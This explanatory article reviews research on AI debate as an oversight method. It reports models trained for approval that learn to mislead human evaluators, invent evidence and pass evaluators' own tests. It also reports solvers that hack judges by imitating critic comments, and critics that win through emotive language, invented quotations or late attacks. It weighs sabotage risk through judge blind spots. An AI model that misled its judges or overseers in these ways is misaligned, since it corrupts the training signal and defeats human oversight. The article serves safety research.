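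The main worry about the model is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Developers could try to show that the model can't scheme in this way, but Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether that argument would work for a sufficiently capable judge.

Systematic error also affects the first claim, for which developers need evidence that the agent has not held back from strategies that would earn it much more reward. If the judge has exploitable blind spots, judge hacking is one of those strategies, and an agent that explored everything would find it. Buhl and colleagues accept that more exploration may not improve results when the reward is unreliable. The continued training in the third claim relies on the same kind of judge, so it would reward the same mistakes.

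The fourth claim is about how much damage the judge's errors could do. Since nobody knows which errors will remain, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent makes each one as harmful as possible, and argue that sabotage would still take more bad actions than the agent could get away with. This argument depends on an accurate estimate of the error rate. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% of them are bad, it has about ten chances to do harm, but if the judge's blind spots let through 1%, it has about a hundred.

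Buhl and colleagues do not think the overall argument is strong with current techniques, and they expect getting good human judgements to be one of the hardest parts. They hope better protocols will help, for instance by letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, as Bob can in Irving's proposal. They also plan a stricter check on each research paper the agent produces. A version of the model trained for checking would debate the paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. This would catch most false papers that pass a single debate by chance, but a paper that exploited a systematic error could pass every debate.

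## What happens when models are trained to win the verdict

Judge hacking requires a debater that can find arguments people accept, whether or not the arguments are true. AI systems already persuade people better than skilled humans do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

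In the first experiment, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points more than a chat on an unrelated subject did. The top tenth of 1,154 contestants in a persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2 points, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points.

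Many of the debaters then practised with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still fell 4.1 points short. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI wait a minute and a half before each message and write about 55 words, instead of replying immediately with almost 300. This cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

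The AI was also better at raising money. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the change in opinion was temporary, with the AI's effect shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading would not help in debate, because the judge rules as soon as the argument ends. However, nobody argued the other side in these conversations, and the policy statements had no agreed correct answer. The experiments show how easily an AI can change a judge's mind, but not whether training it to do so would favor true or false answers.

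### Selecting the most persuasive argument

Earlier results suggested that more persuasive debaters can help a judge find the truth, as long as both sides improve. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had AI systems use verified quotations to debate stories the judge could not read, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model, standing in for the judge, rated most convincing. This method, called best-of-N sampling, requires no answer key or retraining.

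With the best debaters, human judges were 88% accurate in debate and 78% accurate in consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Across 20 debaters of varying skill, the more persuasive ones had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer, and a model judge became more accurate. In consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training leaves models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection has more room to improve their defense of wrong answers.

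Human judges gave 161 wrong verdicts out of 953, and Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all of them. The judges had erred in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, which works out at about 60 debates and 100 consultancies. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often when the story contained one that clearly settled the matter. In 26%, it had failed to answer its opponent properly. The judge had misread the debate or overlooked evidence in 25%. In another 26%, quotations could not easily demonstrate the correct answer. (A debate could have several causes.)

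These causes help explain why more skilful debaters led to better verdicts. Most errors in debate happened because the honest debater argued less well than it could have, so a more skilful one would presumably have prevented many of them. In 74% of the wrongly judged consultancies, by contrast, the judge failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and a more skilful consultant would hide that evidence better.

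The result also depended on what the judge could verify. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate because the dishonest side could lie more easily. The researchers also had to limit the length of speeches because their main model judge favored longer arguments, even less truthful ones.

### Training for human approval

Best-of-N sampling can only choose among arguments that a model already writes, whereas training can make previously rare arguments common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined the effects of training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when nobody argues against the model.

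Wen and colleagues trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, which predict human ratings. One was trained on human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected, and the other on general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

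People then had three minutes to check the answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. The table shows how training affected their verdicts. The false acceptance rates cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
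|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not simply paying less attention.

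On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and defended its wrong answers more consistently. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so people had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

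When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of predicted approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The evaluators might have done better with more time, and the models were weak by current standards. Still, nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. A detector that used a model's internal activity had identified deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the models trained for predicted approval.

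### Training a solver and a critic together

In the study by Wen and colleagues, the human judges had no opposing debater to point out invented evidence. Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly raise judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first to report that such training could raise it, on reading comprehension questions where each debater was assigned a side. Because a debater with an assigned side cannot learn to choose better answers, this result leaves open whether debate training improves the answers a model gives by itself.

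*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from a team at Google DeepMind, tested this on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. A solver wrote a solution and a final answer, a critic objected, and a judge decided whether the final answer was right. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both solver and critic with different instructions, and training updated it in both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems and did not change during training. The solver started slightly below that accuracy but soon exceeded it.

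The judge gives eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favor the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team compared this with a baseline that had no critic, so the judge read only the solution, and with training from an answer key. When training with a judge, with or without a critic, the team used the key only to measure the results.

Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the intended task better. To measure it, the team tracked the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

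MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP counts right answers that the judge accepts, TN wrong answers that it rejects, FP wrong answers that it accepts, and FN right answers that it rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 out of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.69. The solver then learns to sound more convincing without getting better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 69 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The reward rises from 69% to 93%, but the MCC falls to 0.33. The team counted a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

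Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

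With a critic, the judge's MCC took much longer to decline, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The DeepMind team put the probability that debate had a higher peak than training without a critic at 99.87%, but acknowledged that this was overconfident because it treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

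The steadier accuracy matters more than the extra two points. On a task without an answer key, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so they might easily train past it. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the critic's effect. To keep debate training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower learning could also have delayed the hacking. But it would not obviously explain the higher peak, and the solver's progress had already levelled off about 40% of the way through training.

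The team also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The solver without a critic then hacked the judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed this, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further, although the reply had made no difference with the normal judge. Two alternatives to debate that needed less compute failed. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, hacking came sooner than in the baseline. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and declined faster.

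In another test, the team told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction with or without a critic, and peak accuracy was about the same as usual. The team calls this a fairly mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead during earlier training might be harder to correct.

### Hacks that work on new questions

Optimizing models for persuasion might help what they learn carry over to new questions better than training them from an answer key. Reedi makes this case in *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, which argues that models optimized for truth tend to learn brittle reasoning that fails in unfamiliar contexts. In that project, two models debated, a third picked the winner, and an evolutionary search improved the debaters' prompts without changing the models themselves.

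The DeepMind experiments show a similar pattern but suggest a less encouraging interpretation. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new problems was much smaller with a judge than with an answer key, and this difference grew when the team used only a fifth of the training problems. The researchers suspect that a judge's exploitable errors are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one, so a trick that convinces the judge on one problem would also work on the next. If so, a reward that carries over well to new questions is evidence of better reasoning only if accuracy carries over too.

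### A critic that wins too often

The critic can hack the judge as well. When the DeepMind team didn't limit the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, which worked but may also have prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors.

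Even with a limit, the critic did not become honest. In most runs, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. It wrote in bold and capitals, and with the weakened judge it invented quotations from the solution.

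The team tolerates some of this because only the solver's first answer matters after training. They see the critic as similar to a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is innocent. The analogy works only if the judge can tell a real flaw from an invented one. When the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for judging solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it learned slowly. They think the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

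Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, saw more severe hacking by a critic in a similar experiment. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The questions were harder problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In the shorter version of the debate, the critic replied once to the proposed solution. The longer version added an answer from the proposer and a final reply from the critic.

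The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training in both versions, staying above that of a model trained without a critic and below that of one trained with an answer key. But after the first 50 training steps of the longer version, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to call a solution correct in its first reply and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer respond.

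Wells and colleagues repeated the experiment with a copy of the debaters' model as judge. The same hacking developed more slowly, but debate no longer had a clear advantage over training without a critic. This judge classified solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic had little to add. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

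The results come from one run per condition, and Wells and colleagues had put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for training without a critic. They blame the protocol for the hacking because the critic spoke last and gained nothing from honesty. They suggest penalizing objections that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but had not yet tested either change.

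### Why a hacked judge can still teach

A proposer can improve even while the judge rejects most of its correct answers, probably because of how the reward works. Wells and colleagues had the proposer attempt each problem eight times and subtracted the average reward from each attempt's reward, so the model learned only from differences between attempts.

Suppose half of the answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.55, so a right answer earns 0.35 more than average and a wrong one 0.35 less. If a harsh critic reduces those acceptance rates to 10% and 2%, the average falls to 0.06, and right answers earn 0.04 more than average and wrong ones 0.04 less. The training signal is much weaker and noisier, but it still favors right answers.

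A solver that hacks the judge does more damage than a critic that attacks everything. The critic mostly causes false rejections, but a solver trained without a critic learns to cause false acceptances. If imitating the judge gets 95% of solutions accepted, right or wrong, a right answer gets no more reward than a wrong one, and training rewards the imitation instead. This is roughly what happened to the DeepMind baseline.

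The critic's hacking is harmless only while the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Once the critic's objections defeat right and wrong answers equally often, the proposer learns nothing useful from the verdict, which may be why accuracy collapsed when the DeepMind critic could write at any length. Training takes longer to reach that point when the judge can check objections. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study had verified quotations, and the normal DeepMind judge worked through the mathematics step by step. The weakened DeepMind judge and the small Llama judge were less able to check objections, and emphatic language swayed them more easily.

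Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training as well as the proposer. In preliminary DeepMind experiments, training the proposer against a fixed critic worked no better than using no critic, and the team concluded that training the two together was essential. But in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. They tested this on programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs, using best-of-N sampling as a substitute for training that takes less compute.

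The two results may not conflict. Best-of-N sampling keeps the proposer close to its original behavior, which a fixed critic can probably still criticize well. Over a long training run, a solver has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. The DeepMind experiments with fixed critics also differed from those of Gould and colleagues in other ways, including the models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

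The length of training could also explain why models trained without a critic had such different results in the two mathematics experiments. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the models' accuracy was still rising when training ended. They based their estimate of a run's cost on 100 steps, and they had chosen problems on which their model already did well. In the DeepMind baseline, accuracy also rose at first and fell only later, so stopping that run early would have made training without a critic look safe.

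## Measuring disagreement among expert judges

Without an answer key like the one in the mathematics experiments, developers would have to ask experts whether a judge's verdicts are right. But experts disagree, and they disagree far more about where an argument goes wrong than about whether its answer is right.

### What experts can disagree about

Two experts who read the same solution may disagree about the final answer, about whether the solution contains an error, or about which step is wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured all three kinds of disagreement. They took physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI systems, and had three language models each write a solution in numbered steps. In a pilot, the lead author marked nine solutions to serve as worked examples and recorded a training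 video. Six annotators then independently marked 18 other solutions.

| What the annotators judged | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 0.930 |
| Whether the trace contains an error | 0.859 |
| Which step is the first wrong one, exactly | 0.434 |
| Which step is the first wrong one, give or take one step | 0.643 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who give the same verdict. Six annotators form 15 pairs. If five of them see an error in a trace and one does not, 10 pairs agree, so the trace's pairwise agreement is 10/15, or 0.67.

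Eighteen traces on six questions is a small sample, but the drop from the first row to the third is large. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because annotators have more ways to differ when choosing among ten or more steps than when choosing between yes and no.

The judge of a debate also has an easier task than these annotators, who had to search for the first error. Debaters give the judge a single disputed step. Two annotators who named different steps might both have agreed, if asked, that each step was false, so 0.434 probably exaggerates how much expert judges would disagree about a disputed step. It is a better measure of how hard the task is for an honest debater, who has to find the flaw.

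Experts can also reject the same step for different reasons. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had experts mark errors in solutions and arguments on medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and the artificial language Lojban. On the legal arguments, they compared another expert's answers with those of the lawyers who had set the labels. This expert caught 82% of the flawed sentences but explained the error the same way in only 59%. A language model judged whether the explanations matched, so the 59% figure is approximate. A statistic based only on verdicts would count all of the 82% as agreement.

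### How the physics labels were settled

For the main study, Yeadon and colleagues needed one label for each of 237 traces, with three traces for each of 79 questions. Physicists labelled 174 of these traces. In total, the physicists made 204 annotations covering 198 traces, some of which the team later dropped, so at most six traces had a second human reader.

Two language models produced a separate set of labels. Claude Opus 4.8 marked every trace, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also marked the traces independently, though it had written a third of them itself. Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. The physicists and the models agreed about the final answer on 95.6% of the traces that both had labelled, and about the presence of an error on 79.3%. When both named a wrong step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% if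 they had picked steps at random.

The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and consulted two newer models while doing so. The final labels were a correct answer with no error for 130 traces, a wrong answer for 83, and a correct answer with an error in the reasoning for 24. The author's decision determined the labels of 42 traces (18%), including 16 of the 24 with a correct answer and faulty reasoning. Hiding the source of each label keeps the author from favoring people over models, but those 16 labels still depend on one person's reading. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that the people and models setting the labels could see the reference answer, which may have made subtle errors in correct-answer traces easier to miss.

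In the pilot, the annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. Models often try one approach, find that it does not work, and switch to another. One annotator may call the abandoned attempt a wrong step, and another may call it ordinary problem-solving. The team decided that abandoning an approach is not an error, but that a false statement made while trying it is, even if the model later corrects it. For example, a trace that applies conservation of energy and then abandons the idea contains an error only if it applied the law incorrectly.

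The team also recorded the earliest false step, even if it was harmless. If step 2 misreads a height R as 2R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the answer, the label is step 2. These rules made labels more consistent, but they count many harmless errors. Of the 24 errors in correct-answer traces, eight were in exploratory passages or were later corrected, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer. Only two undermined the argument. In one, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model's argument was instead that the amplitude goes down, but "down" happened to be the right answer for the frequency too.

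A debate judge would need a different rule. Under the physics rule, a dishonest debater could attack a correct answer by pointing to an error that was corrected later in the trace, and the judge would have to uphold the objection. The judge should therefore also decide whether the answer depends on the disputed step.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of matching verdicts, can be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. The pilot annotators also rated how coherent each solution was, and a single score made up 92.2% of their ratings. Two people who each gave that score 92.2% of the time without reading the solutions would agree on at least 85% of them. Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question because the ratings carried almost no information.

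Cohen's kappa corrects for this when the same two judges mark every item:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement we would expect by chance if each judge gave verdicts at random but kept their own rate of each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two experts each mark 100 steps:

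| | Second expert: sound | Second expert: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: sound | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First expert: flawed | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 85 of the 100 steps, so p_o is 0.85. By chance, both would say "sound" with probability 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766 and "flawed" with probability 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016, so p_e is about 0.78. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 if p_e is not rounded first. It is low because the experts agree on only five of the 20 steps that at least one of them called flawed.

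Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the experts had agreed on 45 sound steps and 40 flawed ones, and still disagreed on the other 15, 8 one way and 7 the other, their raw agreement would again be 85% but kappa would be 0.70. Kappas therefore can't be safely compared between a set of traces where errors are common and one where they are rare.

Cohen's kappa doesn't cover larger groups. Fleiss' kappa does, as long as every item gets the same number of verdicts, and the verdicts can come from different people. Its p_o is the average pairwise agreement. Its p_e is the sum of the squared shares of each verdict, pooled over all judges. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

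α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement we would get by pairing all the verdicts at random. Alpha works with any number of judges and with missing verdicts, and it can count some disagreements as worse than others. This is useful when experts name the first wrong step, because naming steps 5 and 6 is a smaller disagreement than naming steps 5 and 12. On the 100 steps above, Fleiss' kappa is 0.31 and alpha is 0.32, so the choice hardly matters with two judges and no missing verdicts.

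| Statistic | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | As a first look, reported with the share of each verdict |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two judges mark every item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Every item gets the same number of verdicts, from two or more judges |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Some verdicts are missing, or near misses should count as partial agreement |

Recchia and colleagues give enough detail to calculate Fleiss' kappa for two of their subject areas. Two reviewers read each of 2,383 sentences in AI-written arguments about surgery. Both flagged 598 of the sentences, neither flagged 1,306, and only one flagged the remaining 479. Raw agreement was therefore 80%, and kappa was 0.56. For the 1,938 sentences about Lojban, agreement was 84% and kappa was 0.65. Agreement was better in both areas than in the invented example, but the experts still disagreed on about a fifth of the surgery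 sentences and a sixth of the Lojban sentences.

The share of unanimous decisions is harder to interpret, because it falls as judges are added. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 policy debates between language models and had six model judges, two copies each of three models, decide each one. The judges were unanimous in 23 debates (38.3%). One judge dissented in 11, two dissented in 19, and seven debates split three to three. If six judges each had an independent 85% chance of picking the same winner, they would also be unanimous only 38% of the time.

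Pairwise agreement among these judges works out to 70%. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is at least 50%, so Fleiss' kappa cannot be above 0.40. Even 0.40 would be weak, especially since half of the judges were copies of the other half. Prasad and Nguyen chose not to base their main findings on the panel. The debates had no correct answers, so the figures measure only whether the judges agreed. Policy questions may also divide judges more than a step in a proof would.

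### Estimating error rates without ground truth

Agreement statistics cannot tell us which judge is right when two differ. The Dawid-Skene method, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979, tries to work this out from the verdicts alone. It assumes that every step is really either sound or flawed, and that each judge has two error rates, one for missing flawed steps and one for rejecting sound ones. It then proceeds as follows:

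1. Label each step by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as true, and estimate each judge's two error rates and the overall share of flawed steps.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each step is flawed, so that more reliable judges count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The third stage can overrule a majority. Suppose 20% of steps are flawed. Judge A catches 90% of flawed steps and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, while judges B and C each catch 60% and wrongly reject 30%. Now suppose A calls a step flawed and B and C call it sound. If the step is flawed, the chance of these verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is sound, the chance is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives a 60% probability that A is right.

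The method needs at least three judges. Two judges can produce four patterns of verdicts, but only three of the pattern frequencies are independent, which is too few to determine four error rates and the share of flawed steps. Three judges can produce eight patterns with seven independent frequencies, exactly enough to determine six error rates and that share. We must also assume that the judges are right more often than not, because a panel that was nearly always wrong would fit the same data. Yeadon and colleagues could not have used the method on their physicists, because almost every trace had only one human reader.

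A more serious limitation is that the method assumes judges err independently, so that once we know whether a step is flawed, one judge's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. Suppose five judges read 100 steps of code, ten of which are flawed because a routine's name does not match what the routine does. Four judges trust the names and accept all ten. The fifth reads the code and rejects them. The majority vote labels the ten steps sound, so the second stage counts no errors by the four judges and ten false rejections by the fifth. The third stage then gives the fifth judge less weight, and further repetitions reinforce the mistake. The method therefore rates the most accurate judge as the least accurate, and more steps of the same kind would only increase its confidence in that rating.

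Experts' errors seem to coincide in practice. Recchia and colleagues picked 319 medical exam questions, most of them because GPT-4 had got them wrong, and had two clinicians answer each one. The clinicians could look things up, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. One clinician answered every question and matched the answer key on 52% of them. The doctors who took turns as the second clinician matched it on about 54%. If the errors had been independent, both clinicians would have been wrong on about 71 questions, but both were wrong on 97. This excess could arise simply because some questions were harder than others, or because the answer key contained mistakes.

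The best protection against an error shared by four of five judges is to include some steps whose correctness researchers know by other means, such as running the code. These steps would show that the fifth judge was right, but only if they resemble the steps the four judges get wrong, so researchers need some idea of what the error might be.

### Ambiguity, missing expertise and mistakes

A kappa of 0.31 might come from unclear questions, experts who don't know enough, or simple mistakes. Each of these causes needs a different response, and you can't tell from kappa alone which ones are present.

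More expertise does not resolve an ambiguous question. In *FindTheFlaws*, one Lojban reviewer objected to 18 of the 48 questions because both answers broke certain rules of sentence construction. The other reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking such a rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. The conference version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) excludes all 72 arguments about those questions from the set it marks as reliable. Similarly, Yeadon and colleagues dropped a physics question about metal fatigue because the answer key assumed a limit of ten million load cycles, while one million is just as standard and gives a different answer.

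Researchers can reword such questions, state which convention applies, or drop them. A debate judge needs to be able to call a question undetermined, or a debater can win by picking the more convenient reading. This happened in six of the 24 wrongly judged debates that Kenton and colleagues read.

When experts lack the relevant knowledge, the remedy is a different expert or more time. Most of the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* had trained for British practice, but the exam was American. Recchia and colleagues set aside the 97 questions that both clinicians missed because they could not tell whether the questions were hard, had wrong answer keys, or reflected different national standards. Another dozen British doctors might well have given the same answers. For a set of graduate-level science questions, the team reassigned questions whenever an expert said they lacked the background. Reassignment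 is possible only if experts can decline to judge without losing pay or standing.

Plain mistakes are the easiest to fix because a second reading or a test usually exposes them. Two programmers judged whether each of 650 programs solved its problem. In 32 cases, they disagreed with each other or with the original label, and a computer science lecturer made the final decision. The team still had to remove two problems because the correct output depended on the version of the programming language used.

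One way to find the cause of a disagreement is to have each expert write down which step they dispute and why, then read the other's reason. If one of them immediately sees a slip, the disagreement came from a mistake. If they agree on the facts but apply different rules, the question is ambiguous. If one cannot assess the other's reason, that expert lacks the necessary expertise. This method isn't foolproof, since an expert may give in to a confident colleague.

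### Findings tied to steps

Judges sometimes appear to disagree only because they noticed different things. A judge who doesn't mention a step may have checked it and found it sound, or may have skimmed it. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to look for errors in long solutions, mostly to olympiad mathematics problems. For each error they reported, the models had to name the step, quote it, explain what was wrong and rate how serious it was.

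Step 3 of one solution was the claim that every root of a certain polynomial except 1 has an absolute value below 1. The juror pointed out that in the simplest case the polynomial is (r − 1)(r + 2), which has the root −2. Anyone who knows school algebra, including a second judge who missed the error, can check this without reading the rest of the solution.

Majority voting on each step found only 38% to 63% of the flawed steps, because the models rarely named exactly the same ones. However, 86% to 93% of the steps it flagged were flawed. Wang and colleagues included this vote only as a simple baseline for the two methods they had designed for combining findings. In one of these, consolidation, a single model received the problem, the solution and all the findings, with a warning that nobody had verified them. It checked each finding, merged duplicates and looked for anything the other models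 had missed.

They scored the results by balanced F1, which is high only if the judge both flags flawed steps and does not flag sound ones. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 80.3 with consolidation, compared with about 69 for the best single copy. Accepting every flag from any juror produced most of this gain, so most of it came from pooling what different jurors had noticed.

The scores measure only whether the models flagged the right steps, and a model can flag a faulty step for a bad reason. In a separate test, a model retried 877 solutions in which the jury had found errors. It reached the right answer 71.2% of the time when told only which steps were wrong, and 76.2% when it also received the explanations and severity ratings. The explanations were therefore useful on average, though any single one could be wrong.

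Wang and colleagues also counted every later step that builds on an error as wrong, whereas Yeadon and colleagues recorded only the first error. Two experts following these different rules could label most steps of a trace differently even if they agreed completely about the mathematics, so comparing step-level agreement between studies requires checking which rule each study used.

### When judges agree and are wrong

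If we changed every "sound" verdict to "flawed" and every "flawed" verdict to "sound", kappa would stay the same. A panel that is always right and a panel that is always wrong both get a kappa of 1. High agreement is useful evidence of accuracy only if we have some reason to think the judges would not all make the same error.

One reason judges may all make the same error is that they trust the same source. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 had wrong or physically defective reference answers. They also tested how a wrong reference affects judges by giving seven language models traces with wrong answers, along with an answer described as known to be correct. That answer was correct in one condition and was the trace's own wrong answer in the other.

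With the false reference, the share of traces in which the models reported an error fell by 66 percentage points, to well below the rate with no reference. The share fell for all seven models. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact first error without a reference. The model passed the trace in 55% of these cases when the false reference matched the wrong answer, compared with 1% when the reference was true.

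When a false reference contradicted a sound reasoning trace, the models also reported errors 58 points more often, and 83% of the new reports named a step in the middle of the trace. The models had been told to trust the reference, so following it was not irrational. But their agreement came from the reference, and anyone who saw only the verdicts would have mistaken that agreement for seven independent checks of the physics.

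A correct reference can mislead researchers too. It raised the models' average score from 0.64 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance, but showed no sign of helping them find errors in traces with correct answers. A rule that ignores the reasoning and compares the final answers would have scored 0.89.

People can also pick up cues from researchers. After the first 149 medical questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the language model they were reviewing did badly on this set. The clinician who reviewed every question then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%), but the rate of agreement did not change among the doctors who shared the other role. Experts should therefore record their verdicts before they see a reference answer, a colleague's opinion or a track record.

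Judges can also agree because they share a preference. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the side opposing the proposal won 71.7% of the time, although the researchers had worded the proposals to be fair to both sides. That side may have argued better, or the judges may have shared a preference for it, in which case some of the 23 unanimous decisions reflect that preference.

Like error rates, experts' agreement on ordinary steps may be a poor guide to their agreement on the steps that trained debaters bring to the judge. Measuring agreement on the debaters' steps is better but still not enough, because a debater would benefit most from a false step that every expert on the panel accepts, and such a step would raise the panel's measured agreement.

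## Whether a panel decides better than one judge

A panel of judges can outvote a member who misreads a step, but only if most members judge the step correctly. A debater can try to make most of them misjudge it.

### When a majority is better or worse than its members

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges K choose between two answers. Each is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

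P = Σ C(K, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(K − k), summed from k = (K + 1)/2 to K,

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of K. If p is above one half, P is higher than p, rises as judges join, and approaches 1 as the panel grows.

If seven judges decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time. But if a misleading argument cuts each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 29% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

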